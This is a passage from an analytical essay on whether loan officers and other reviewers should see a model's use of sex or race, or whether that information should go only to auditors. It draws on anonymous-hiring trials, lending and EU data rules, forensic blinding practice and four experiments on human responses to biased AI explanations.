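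The researchers counted applicants as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighborhood. *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary from the research network J-PAL, reports that these candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary résumés and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points. According to early results in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, anonymous résumés cut a minority candidate's chance of an interview from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22 and raised everyone else's from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6. The average number of interviews and job offers per vacancy didn't change, so blinding had moved opportunities from minority candidates to everyone else.

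Part of the explanation is that the firms that volunteered were already more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than those that declined. Anonymity stopped them from favoring these candidates, and the trial couldn't show what anonymity would have done at firms that discriminated against them. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* cautions that a compulsory scheme might have had quite different results.

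### How blinding can remove helpful context

The French researchers also found that the volunteer firms were more forgiving of gaps in a minority candidate's work history. Such gaps were more common among minority candidates. Without a name or address, the employer could see that an applicant had spent a year out of work but not that the applicant came from a neighborhood where work was hard to find.

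This can hurt minority candidates even if the recruiter has no prejudice and no wish to favor anyone. Take some invented numbers. One applicant in five belongs to a minority, and half of the applicants in each group are suitable for the job. Minority applicants have more trouble finding work whatever their ability, so 40% of the suitable ones and 60% of the unsuitable ones have a gap in their résumé. Among other applicants, the figures are 10% and 40%. For a minority applicant with a gap, the chance of being suitable is

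$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 40\%.$$

The same calculation gives 20% for anyone else with a gap. A blinded recruiter has to use one figure for both.

| Chance that the applicant is suitable | Minority, with gap | Others, with gap | Anyone without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter knows the group | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Recruiter is blinded | 27% | 27% | 60% |

The recruiter who knows each applicant's group correctly rates both groups at 50% on average. The blinded recruiter rates minority applicants at 43% on average and other applicants at 52%, because half of the minority applicants have a gap and only a quarter of the others do.

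Supporters of blinding can fairly reply that the recruiter in the first row judges the same gap differently depending on the applicant's origin, which is the practice they want to end, even if it helps the minority here. A recruiter with a mistaken belief about the group could do as much harm in the same way. The recruiter needs to know the reason for the gap, and an application form can ask for that without asking where the applicant's parents were born. Still, the designer has to know which facts need context, and the French trial suggests that it is easy to miss one.

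The risk is smaller if the bank hides only the model's use of the attribute and doesn't change the applicant's file. A loan officer whose explanation chart leaves out sex can still read in the file that a woman stopped working for a year to have a child. The French result is therefore mainly evidence against removing the attribute from the file.

### Gothenburg's anonymous forms

A Swedish trial had better results, though they varied by group and by stage of hiring. Between October 2004 and June 2006, two districts of Gothenburg hid applicants' identities from the managers who chose whom to interview for jobs in schools, day care centers, health services and other local services. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007; journal version 2012) compares these districts with a third that hired in the usual way, using data on 3,529 applicants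 for 109 openings.

Applicants to the two districts described their education and experience on a form but did not name their school, because a foreign school would have revealed where many of them came from. After managers chose whom to interview, the personnel office gave them the full applications, including names.

The city hadn't chosen at random which districts used anonymous forms, so the researchers couldn't just compare how many women each district hired. They compared applicants for the same opening, adjusted for qualifications, and measured how much worse women did than men, and immigrants than people of Swedish origin. They checked whether those differences were smaller in the districts with anonymous forms.

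| | Chance of an interview | Chance of a job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Higher with anonymous forms | Higher with anonymous forms |
| Applicants of non-Western origin | Higher with anonymous forms | No effect found |

The interview may have canceled the gain for applicants of non-Western origin, since employers could then see who the applicants were. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, warns that the estimates are too uncertain to establish this.

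Other differences between the districts could also have affected the results. The comparison district was poorer, and 48% of its residents were foreign-born, against 15% and 28% in the other two. Its personnel staff disliked anonymous forms because they thought these would hinder their efforts to hire a more diverse workforce, and anonymous applications had roughly that effect at the French firms. Each anonymous opening also drew about half as many applicants, perhaps because the extra form put people off. The researchers tried to allow for such differences, but they couldn't rule out hidden ones the way a randomized experiment would have.

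A more recent pilot in Helsinki supports the view that voluntary participation explains much of the French result. Kanninen and Kiviholma's *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* studies the city's use of anonymous hiring for some job titles. The practice increased the hiring of applicants with foreign names and did not affect wages or how long people stayed in the job. When managers could choose whether to use it, those who opted in differed from those who didn't. Kanninen and Kiviholma conclude that anonymity can work against discrimination, at least if it isn't optional. A bank that wanted to blind its loan officers would presumably make blinding compulsory, so its situation would be closer to Helsinki's than to France's.

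### Taking the attribute out of the model

Because hiding the bar leaves the model's reliance on sex in place, the strongest version of the case for blinding removes sex from the model as well. The three remaining bars in the worked example then add up to the recommendation, so the officer sees a complete explanation with nothing held back. (Proxies can still bring back part of the old pattern if the bank retrains the model.)

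Removing sex from the model is not enough if the officer can still see it in the file. The biased reviewer in the earlier test-score example kept the whole 10-point gap after seeing a group-blind prediction. Without knowing each person's sex, that reviewer would have to estimate 60 for everyone, and the gap would disappear. That estimate would still underrate women slightly, but by far less than before.

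Full blinding of this kind takes work. A bank can drop a column from a table, but someone, or some other software, has to edit cover letters or medical notes before a language model reads them. Gothenburg found that having employees anonymize ordinary applications took far too long, so it switched to a form. Even then, staff had to cover identifying details with whiteout, and about 11% of the forms still gave the applicant's place of education. California now requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from files that omit race, which means removing it from police reports on a large scale.

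In some jobs the reviewer can't avoid knowing the attribute. A parole board may meet the prisoner, and a visa officer has to know an applicant's nationality to apply the immigration rules. The agency can still keep the attribute out of the score, as Amnesty International urged the Dutch government to do with nationality. The official would then know the applicant's nationality but would have no risk score based on it.

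## The case for telling auditors instead

Supporters of split disclosure argue that loan officers and auditors should each get only the information their job requires. A loan officer decides whether an applicant should get a loan, while an auditor checks whether the system treats women and men alike, so only the auditor would see the sex term. This would keep an official-looking figure about women from swaying the officer, while someone with the power to act would still learn that the model uses sex.

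*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight similarly. People in a real-time layer deal with single outputs, those in a systemic layer watch how the system behaves overall, and those in a compliance layer enforce rules and contracts. In one example, an AI scores recorded job interviews. Its transcription software makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, and more still when the applicant's first language isn't English, and these mistakes can lower the score. The hiring manager gets warnings about sound quality and transcription errors, and can ignore any applicant's score. Technicians watch a dashboard of fairness measures and can switch the scoring off. Compliance officers can also stop it, and they judge whether a reported problem is really unfairness.

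Gaube and colleagues don't propose hiding anything from the hiring manager, and they even ask the manager to check for accents that might confuse the software. Split disclosure withholds the sensitive information from the reviewer, so its supporters have to show both that the auditor needs that information and that the reviewer is better off without it.

### Five of each or a thousand of each

Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a loan officer sees only its recommendations. After five men and five women, the officer can estimate the gap between the approval rates, but not well. The standard error, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

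$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of applicants of each sex.

| Applicants of each sex | Standard error | The 20-point gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 points | 0.6 |
| 100 | 6.9 points | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 9.1 |

Among five men and five women, the biased model approves at least as many women as men 37% of the time. A model that approved half of each group would still approve more men than women 38% of the time. The officer can hardly tell these two models apart, but an auditor who sees 1,000 men and 1,000 women almost certainly could.

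A busy loan officer might see about 94 applicants of each sex in a few months, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap in approval rates at the usual 5% significance level. But the officer would have to keep a tally by sex, which few people do while deciding loans. Smaller gaps are also much harder to detect. If approval rates are near 50%, detecting a 2-point gap, about the size found in several recent language models, takes roughly 9,800 applicants of each sex.

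An auditor who submits each file twice, with one line changed, needs fewer files to measure bias. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, 24,024 such pairs gave an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's bias with a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points. Two separate groups of that size, with approval rates near 50%, would have given a standard error of about 0.46 points, because ordinary differences between applicants would have added noise.

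This argument is about why an officer can't infer bias from a handful of outcomes, but an officer who sees a bar of −0.8 for sex can tell from one case that the model uses it. The argument is therefore strongest when the explanation might not name the attribute, as when a model marks down graduates of women's colleges or a language model infers sex from a cover letter. For a simple logistic regression, it is a good reason to inform the auditor, but the case for not informing the officer has to rest on the dangers of anchoring and priming.

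### A split design for the loan desk

The woman in the worked example had a score of −0.1 with the sex term and +0.7 without it. Under split disclosure, the bank's software would compute the explanation with all four terms. It would store the sex term in a file that only authorized staff can open, and log each time someone opens it. It would then recalculate the score without the sex term and compare the two recommendations. Here they differ, so the software would hold the application.

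The next table shows what would happen to this woman and to two others who differ from her only in income.

| Income term | Score with sex term | Score without it | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | −0.1 (refuse) | +0.7 (approve) | Holds the case |
| +1.9 | +0.9 (approve) | +1.7 (approve) | Sends it to the officer, recommending approval |
| +0.1 | −0.9 (refuse) | −0.1 (refuse) | Sends it to the officer, recommending refusal |

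Whenever a case reaches the officer, the visible reasons alone are enough to produce the recommendation. This partly answers the complaint that an officer can't properly approve a decision without knowing its grounds. The officer doesn't know everything the model used, but the part left out made no difference to the recommendation.

The bank should display the probability recalculated without the sex term. The model gives the third woman a 28.9% chance of repaying, which looks hopeless. Without the sex term her chance would be 47.5%, and an officer might well approve her because of, say, a convincing letter from a new employer. If the screen showed 28.9%, the model's bias could decide her case even though it had not changed the recommendation. An officer could also add up the three visible bars, compare the total with the displayed probability, and work out that −0.8 was missing.

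If a bank uses a logistic regression and can recalculate every score without the applicant's sex, it should usually just delete that term from the model. The split design is more useful when the attribute's effect is harder to isolate, as in a language model. To check a language model, the software would change the name and pronouns in the application and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the answer flipped, the software would hold the case.

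Every month, say, the auditor would review many files together, comparing approval rates, counting the held cases and rerunning a sample of applications with the applicant's sex changed. The auditor would also look for proxies the hold can't catch, such as attendance at a women's college. The auditor needs the power to pause the model and reopen past decisions, and the bank should decide beforehand which results would trigger either step. Otherwise the bank will collect evidence of discrimination that no one has to act on.

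### What a hold gives away, and who waits

In the worked example, the sex term lowers women's scores, and I assume it is zero for men. The software would then hold only women's applications. An officer who noticed a hold would learn that the applicant was a woman and that she would have been denied the loan because of her sex, which is most of what the bar would have shown.

Holding other cases at random would disguise these ones poorly. Suppose the test catches 60 women among 500 women and 500 men. If the bank adds 60 random holds from the remaining applicants, women will still make up about 73% of the held cases, and another 60 people will wait for their money. It would be better to send held cases straight to a separate team, so that the loan officer never sees them, though a small bank might struggle to staff one.

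Leaving out a reason can also mislead the officer, even if the remaining reasons are accurate. An officer who has never seen sex listed in an explanation may assume that the model doesn't use it and tell an applicant so.

Dividing the work also creates a risk that each person will assume someone else is dealing with the problem. Gaube and colleagues noticed this when they wrote out the duties of the two overseers in their hiring example. A loan officer who knows that an auditor checks for bias may stop looking for it, including the kinds that only someone reading the file would notice.

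The most serious objection is that waiting for an audit harms applicants. An auditor who relied on approval rates would need about 94 women's applications to have a good chance of detecting the 20-point gap. By then, the model would have refused about 19 women who would have got loans at the men's approval rate. For a 2-point gap, the auditor would need about 9,800 women's applications, and the model would have refused about 196 such women. Reopening a decision months later may not help someone who wanted the loan for a house that has since been sold.

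The hold protects a woman without making her wait for the audit if the sex term itself would have changed her result. It doesn't help a woman the model rejected because of her college. Running paired tests before the bank uses the model would catch some of these biases earlier, as long as the auditor thinks to change the right line.

### Software that watches for unfairness

Some researchers would rather give frontline reviewers better tools for noticing unfairness themselves. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this as a signal detection task, in which a person has to distinguish unfair outputs (the signal) from the rest (the noise). A fairness monitor is software that makes unfair outputs easier to detect.

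The monitor that Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) designed in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* compares each real applicant with invented ones. Its designers first choose a way to measure the difference $d$ between two applicants, and a limit $f(d)$ on how far apart the model may place them. The monitor searches for the invented applicant who comes closest to breaking the limit, or breaks it by the most, and reports

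$$\text{fairness score} = \frac{f(d) - \text{difference between the model's outputs}}{f(d)}.$$

A score of 1 means the model treats the two applicants identically, and a negative score means the difference between them exceeds the limit. Suppose the bank allows a difference of 5 percentage points between applicants who differ only in sex. The model gives the woman in the worked example a 47.5% chance of repaying and would give an otherwise identical man 66.8%, 19.3 points more. Her fairness score is $(5 - 19.3)/5 \approx -2.9$, because the difference is almost four times the limit.

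Biewer and colleagues illustrate the monitor with an invented university that uses a model to score 4,096 applicants to a doctoral program. The model uses each applicant's grades, a test and the ranking of their previous university, and has no data on race. An employee rejects applicants with low scores unless something seems wrong with the scoring, and the monitor flags three applicants for a closer look. One of them, Alexa, has a score low enough for rejection. A hypothetical applicant identical to her except for having attended the university ranked one place below hers would have passed. The employee investigates and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of color, so the monitor has helped to uncover possible racial discrimination by the model.

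This weakens the argument that only an auditor has enough cases to find bias. The monitor can run many comparisons for one applicant and give the reviewer a specific reason to distrust one recommendation. But this doesn't settle what the reviewer should see. On a loan application, the invented counterpart might be the same applicant with only the sex changed, and showing it would reveal as much as the bar does. A bank that favored split disclosure could send the alert to the team that handles held cases.

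The monitor may also run out of time before it finds an unfair comparison, so a good score doesn't prove the model is fair. Biewer and colleagues say that choosing suitable limits and distance measures is an open research problem. They also say the monitor needs a proper interface and tests with real users, so it is too early to say how much it would help reviewers.

Monitors that track whole groups are better suited to auditors. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) introduces monitors that update their assessment of a system's fairness after each event. They require no knowledge of the system's internal workings, so an outside organization could run them. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that attaches statistical error bounds to its results, which should discourage an auditor from drawing strong conclusions from a sample as small as five applicants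 of each sex. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays fairness measures in real time for systems such as those used in lending and hiring.

### The firewall in small-business lending

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and American lenders generally may not ask applicants for that information. Small-business lending is an exception, because Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect demographic data from small businesses, partly to help regulators enforce fair-lending laws. It also keeps these data from the people who decide on the loans, an arrangement known as the firewall.

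The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed its section 1071 rule on May 1, 2026. According to its *Unofficial Redline of the Small Business Lending Reconsideration Final Rule* (2026), the rule now applies to lenders that made at least 1,000 covered small-business loans in each of the past two years, up from 100. It counts a business as small if its annual revenue is $1 million or less, down from $5 million. Lenders must ask whether the business is minority-owned or women-owned and ask for the ethnicity, race and sex of anyone who directly owns at least 25% of it, but applicants may refuse to answer. The revised rule took effect on June 30, 2026 (FBT Gibbons, *CFPB Narrows Section 1071 Rule, Reshaping Coverage for Small Business Lenders*), but lenders don't have to start collecting data until January 1, 2028 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Issues Final Section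 1071 Rule*, 2026).

The CFPB's *§ 1002.108 Firewall* bars any employee or officer who takes part in a decision about a specific application from seeing the answers. That includes someone who only recommends a decision, and a committee member who disagrees with the outcome. The ban doesn't cover people who design the lender's software or policies, or who only collect the answers and pass them on.

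The exception is generous. A lender may give decision-makers access if their jobs may require them to collect, see or use the answers, as with a loan officer who might have to help applicants with the form. The lender must then tell applicants that decision-makers may see their answers, but it doesn't have to hire staff or change its systems to keep the answers from them. It could give all its loan officers access on these grounds, but it would need a separate reason to include its underwriters.

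The firewall also covers only the answers to these questions. An underwriter who knows from a social relationship that a business owner is Black may still decide on the application, so the rule doesn't blind anyone in the way that Gothenburg's anonymous forms were meant to. The rule doesn't deal directly with explanations of a model's output, but it covers any record that identifies how an applicant answered, which would arguably include a bar chart that revealed an answer.

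Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule* notes that the CFPB declined to remove or weaken the firewall in 2026. But under the revised rule, lenders no longer have to report why they refused an application, or the interest rate and fees on a loan they approved. Regulators will be able to see from the reports that a lender refused more women-owned businesses than others, but not why it refused them or whether the women it approved paid more. That is a considerable loss if the point of hiding data from underwriters is that someone else will examine them.

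Many employers follow a simpler version of the same practice. They ask job applicants to fill in a voluntary equal-opportunity form about race, sex or disability, and keep it separate from the application the hiring manager reads. The personnel department can then compare how different groups fare at each stage of hiring. The manager may still learn the same facts from the applicant's name or the interview.

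### Europe's conditions for testing with sensitive data

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or nationality. A European bank could therefore test its model for bias against women under the ordinary data protection rules, but testing for bias against an ethnic minority may require the restricted data.

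Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems, usually their developers, use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. It gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, which can shut some groups out of public services. The change entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, by the privacy association IAPP.

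The permission is now in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. An organization may use these data only as far as is strictly necessary, and only if it meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymization.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorized people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
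- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The words "strictly necessary" were contested. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the practice within that limit, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the final political agreement reinstated the standard.

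Article 4a fits split disclosure better than full disclosure, although it doesn't discuss frontline reviewers. A bank could hardly use a narrow permission to detect and correct bias to justify showing loan officers every applicant's ethnic origin. But two of the conditions complicate disclosure to auditors. The ban on access by other parties could keep out an external auditor, unless the bank runs the tests itself and hands over only the totals. And once the bank has fixed the model and deleted the data, it may no longer be able to work out whose past applications to reopen, so it would need to identify those people before deleting the data.

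Organizations that use AI can also ignore the permission, because its extension to them explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. A bank that would rather not know whether its AI is biased can leave the permission unused.

### Case managers in forensic laboratories

Some forensic laboratories withhold information from experts working on a single case. A fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may be more inclined to see a match in a smudged print. To avoid this, a case manager reads the whole file, deals with the police and gives the examiner only what the comparison requires, such as the prints and the surface they came from.

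The confession may be true and may matter a lot at trial. But it contains no information about whether two prints match, and if it sways the examiner, the court will in effect count it twice. Supporters of split disclosure can similarly argue that an applicant's sex doesn't help the loan officer judge whether her proof of income is genuine.

The fingerprint analogy doesn't hold when the officer has to judge the model's recommendation rather than the documents, because the sex term is part of the score, unlike a confession, which isn't part of the fingerprint comparison. Withholding the sex term is more like not telling the examiner that the microscope distorts the image. Correcting the score first, as in the loan desk design, avoids this problem.

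Laboratories can also control when an examiner sees information. Under sequential unmasking, a procedure first proposed for DNA evidence, the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst then can't use the profile to resolve an ambiguous sample.

A bank could adapt this procedure as a compromise between disclosure and blinding. The officer would record a decision based on income, loan amount and employment, then see the sex term, and could change the decision only by giving a written reason. The officer could object to the model's use of sex, and the auditor could compare the decisions before and after disclosure. If officers mostly changed refusals of women to approvals, disclosure would be helping them correct the model, and if they mostly changed approvals of women to refusals, it would be adding to the bias.

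## Do reviewers correct a bias that the explanation shows them?

A loan officer who sees that sex lowered a woman's score might subtract the effect, or might take it as a reason to doubt her. Four experiments have studied how people react when they learn about an AI's bias while making decisions with it. Explanations made decisions less equal between groups in two of them, while decisions became more equal in the other two, although one of those improvements could be due to chance. All four used members of the public, and none compared a chart that includes the bar for sex with one that leaves it out, which is the choice a bank faces.

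### Noticing the bias and approving fewer women

The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Its 350 participants, all from the United States, each judged ten loan applicants in a first round and ten more in a second. For each applicant, they saw a short profile and the model's prediction, and said on a five-point scale whether the applicant would repay on time. A neutral answer counted as agreeing with the model. Some participants also saw an explanation of the prediction, drawn as bars. In the arm that listed each applicant's sex, the bars showed that the model counted being a woman against an applicant.

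Participants who saw these bars in the first round rated the model's fairness 0.89 points lower, on a five-point scale, than participants who saw only its predictions. They were also 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model. Yet their acceptance rate for women was 13 percentage points lower, or about one woman fewer for every eight they reviewed. Their acceptance rate for men was 4 points lower, which was not statistically significant.

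Participants treated women and men more equally than the model did, with or without the bars, but the bars weakened this correction.

Accuracy rose by about 4 points when participants saw the bars. However, women repaid late more often in these loan records, so anyone who refused more of them would tend to score better, and the gain may not count in favor of explanations.

The researchers also asked participants to explain some of their decisions. Few people mentioned gender when they saw no bars, but many who saw them wrote that they had tried to ignore it. Those who mentioned gender when judging a woman mostly predicted that she would repay or stayed neutral. So the explanation prompted some people to correct the model, but the other participants' decisions more than offset those corrections.

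### Adding a statement that the model is biased

Between the two rounds, everyone in this arm read the model's approval rates for men and women. Acceptance of women then rose by 8 points among those who also had the bars, recovering part of the 13-point drop. It rose by 6 points among those without bars, which was not statistically significant. The ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by about 0.09 in both groups, but neither increase met the researchers' threshold for significance.

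Nobody did a second round without reading the statement, so practice may explain some of the change. The statement also included a warning that unfair systems can limit some groups' access to loans, and an instruction for decision makers to follow the four-fifths rule. A participant who then accepted more women may have been following that instruction, which a bank could give its officers without showing them any bars.

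Goyal and colleagues also compared people who saw both the bars and the statement with people who saw neither. The ratio was 0.01 higher with both, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.81). Based on the published standard error, the true effect is probably between −0.07 and +0.09. The model's own ratio was 0.33 short of equality, so complete disclosure probably closed at most about a quarter of that gap. It had a much clearer effect on opinions, as participants shown both rated the model's fairness one point lower.

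Some of their comments help to explain why their decisions did not match their opinions. One participant who had read the statement still accepted a prediction that a woman would repay late, because the woman seemed to have more negatives than positives. Without the bar for sex, her positives would have outweighed her negatives, as they did for the woman in the worked example. Another participant set gender aside and still supported a similar prediction, judging that the other negatives were enough. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

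### When the bias runs through a college

In the arms of the study where the model used the applicant's university instead of sex, the bars did similar harm. In the first round, participants who saw the bars accepted a share of women 7 percentage points lower than participants who didn't, and the same share of men. But they did not rate the model as less fair, because nothing on the screen mentioned gender.

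Participants who saw no bars relied on their own opinions of the schools, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. Participants who saw bars tended to repeat the scores the bars showed, describing women's colleges as not good and coeducational ones as good. One person who knew that AI can discriminate through proxies suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but couldn't tell from the chart whether the model was discriminating.

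More disclosure helped these participants. The table shows how the second round differed from the first, depending on what they read in between.

| What participants had | Change in women accepted | Change in the ratio of women's to men's acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of bias, no bars | +3 points | +0.04 |
| Statement and chart linking colleges to gender, no bars | +8 points | +0.06 |
| Statement of bias, with bars | +7 points* | +0.10* |
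| Statement and chart linking colleges to gender, with bars | +10 points* | +0.16* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The gains in the last two rows came with a drop of about 2 points in accuracy. The researchers suggest that people without bars had too little information to act on, since they knew the model was biased but not how it had used the college in a given case.

Even here, the disclosures mainly undid the harm that the bars had caused, and participants who saw the bars and all the disclosures did no better than those who saw neither. Compared with participants who saw neither, the ratio was 0.03 lower for those who saw the bars and the statement and 0.03 higher for those who also saw the chart of colleges. Neither difference was significant.

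In this experiment, the bar for the college, a proxy for sex, changed people's decisions about women without making them suspicious, because it looked like an ordinary business reason. People pushed back strongly only when they knew both that the model was biased and which colleges were involved. A bank might therefore be wrong to think that showing a bar for a proxy is safer than showing one for sex.

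### Bids for rentals with Black and White hosts

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, found that explanations could also widen a racial gap. They asked online workers to act as travel agents and bid for one-night rentals in New York City. They analyzed the answers of 459 people after excluding about a third of the original group for inattention. Each listing had a photograph and 21 features, including the host's race. The host had a hidden asking price. A participant whose bid reached it earned half of what was left of the client's budget, and otherwise earned nothing, so the best strategy was to guess the asking price and bid exactly that.

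One group bid without help. The other four saw an AI's estimate of the asking price, from either a high-bias model that marked down Black hosts' listings or a low-bias model trained to treat both racial groups alike. Two of those four groups also saw an explanation based on SHAP, which colored each feature red if it raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it, with darker shades for larger effects. With the high-bias model, being Black always lowered the estimate by a relatively large amount, and the color showed this. With the low-bias model, race made very little difference.

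For each participant, the researchers subtracted the average bid to White hosts from the average bid to Black hosts, measuring both as a share of the client's budget. The median difference was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them (p = 0.025). On a $200 budget, this means bids to Black hosts were $2.20 lower without explanations and $4.60 lower with them. Each participant also bid on two listings that were nearly identical except for the host's race. For a $200 budget, the median gap between these two bids was zero without explanations and $7.20 with them.

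These figures combine the high-bias and low-bias models. In the low-bias half of the sample, the explanations showed that race had almost no weight, so the combined result does not isolate the effect of seeing that race counted. When the researchers compared the five groups in pairs, participants who used the high-bias model with explanations did not differ significantly from those who used it without them. The colors may have made any estimate look better founded, whatever they showed about race.

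The model's degree of bias mattered far more than whether it gave explanations. The median gap was $0.80 with the low-bias model and $16.40 with the high-bias one, on the same $200 budget. Part of the difference arose because, when the high-bias model's estimate was below what participants would have bid unaided, they moved further toward it for Black hosts than for White hosts. As in the loan study, though, participants' bids were less biased than the model's estimates.

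The task also gave travel agents who wanted the largest bonus a financial reason to bid less to Black hosts. Among otherwise similar listings in the data, Black hosts asked $134.60 on average and White hosts asked $161.80. The agents might therefore have read a blue bar next to the host's race as useful information about the market.

The effect did not last once the AI was removed. Participants made ten bids with it and then ten alone, and the five groups did not differ significantly in the second ten. If the explanations had changed participants' beliefs about Black hosts, as Gillis and colleagues' formula describes for a reviewer who learns from a machine, some of the gap should have remained. Participants seem to have relied on the AI's estimate while they could see it and learned little from it. Wang and colleagues add that ten bids without feedback may have been too few for people to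 learn from.

### More overrides, but no better aimed

In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations that revealed a reliance on gender had the opposite effect. The 600 participants read 14 short biographies, decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Everyone received the same recommendations, six of which were wrong and matched the gender stereotype. The recommendation was "teacher" for three women who were professors and "professor" for three men who were teachers.

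One group saw no explanation. A second saw job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights on words that predict a person's gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". Both sets of highlights were accurate, because the researchers had trained a separate model on each set of words and picked biographies on which the two models agreed.

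*When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that people who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. This narrowed the difference in errors about women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook female professors for teachers 41.3% of the time and male professors 21.9% of the time. Highlighting gendered words halved that gap, from about 19 points to 9.7, while highlighting job-related words widened it.

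However, the participants were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these figures do not differ significantly. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time. When the screen highlighted gendered words, participants became more likely to reject the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was one. The gap also narrowed partly because participants mislabeled more of the male professors as teachers.

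People who thought the AI was less fair overrode it more often, but their overrides were no more likely to be correct. Those who gave it the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of its recommendations, and those who gave it the highest rejected 31%. Overrides that corrected a mistake and overrides that introduced one increased in about the same proportion.

A loan officer who behaved like this would become more lenient toward women in general. That would be roughly right if the bank wants sex not to count at all. But if the bank wants the officer to find the particular women the model has misjudged, the experiment provides no evidence that naming the attribute helps.

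### Smaller gaps or just more decisions?

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of the four experiments. In it, 48 Americans decided whether to grant parole to people with criminal records. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias. The order of these three conditions varied from person to person. The chart showed how strongly the AI as a whole was biased against an ethnic group, and how much each feature contributed to that bias.

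To control the experiment, the researchers invented the recommendations and the charts. They made the recommendations right exactly half the time, produced the biases with a random-number generator, and rebuilt the criminal records so that neither sex nor race predicted reoffending.

Daish and colleagues then compared how accurately each participant had judged the two groups. If someone judged 75% of the men correctly and 50% of the women, the gap was 25 points. They ignored the gap's direction because pilot tests suggested that opposite biases in different people would otherwise cancel out. The average gap between the sexes fell from 24.5 points to 17.2 with the AI and to 11.0 with the chart. The gap between the races fell from 26.6 points to 16.7 and then 11.1. They conclude that the charts made people fairer.

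But a gap of this kind shrinks whenever people make more decisions, even if they have no bias at all. In the first condition, a participant judged four men and four women, so one extra mistake about a woman moved the gap by 25 points. In the last, with 16 of each, it moved the gap by about 6. The paper doesn't say how large a gap luck alone would produce, but the calculation is simple. Suppose every decision has a 60% chance of being right, which is close to the accuracy in all three conditions, and that this chance is the same for both groups. If $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers of correct decisions about $n$ women and $n$ men, the expected gap is

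$$E\left|\frac{X}{n}-\frac{Y}{n}\right| \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of decisions therefore roughly halves the gap. The approximation is a little too high for small numbers, so the third column of the table gives exact values.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap expected from chance alone (calculated here) | Reported gap by sex | Reported gap by race |
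|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| With AI | 16 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

People with no bias would have shown almost the same decline. Most of the reported gaps are slightly smaller than the calculation predicts, perhaps because some cases were easier than others, which reduces random variation. The expected fall from chance alone, from the first condition to the last, is 13.0 points, and the reported falls are 13.5 for sex and 15.5 for race. With only 48 participants, an excess of 2.5 points is weak evidence that reviewers corrected a bias.

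The gap between how often participants denied parole to Black and White candidates also falls, from 27.1 to 18.8 to 14.4 percentage points. If participants denied parole to 40% to 60% of candidates overall, chance would produce gaps within about a point of each of these.

Two other results are also easier to explain by chance than by the charts. The gap between the sexes shrank nearly as much as the gap between the races, although the charts concerned only ethnic bias and nobody had told participants that the AI might discriminate by sex. And participants agreed with the AI almost as often with the chart (56.6% of the time) as without it (58.9%).

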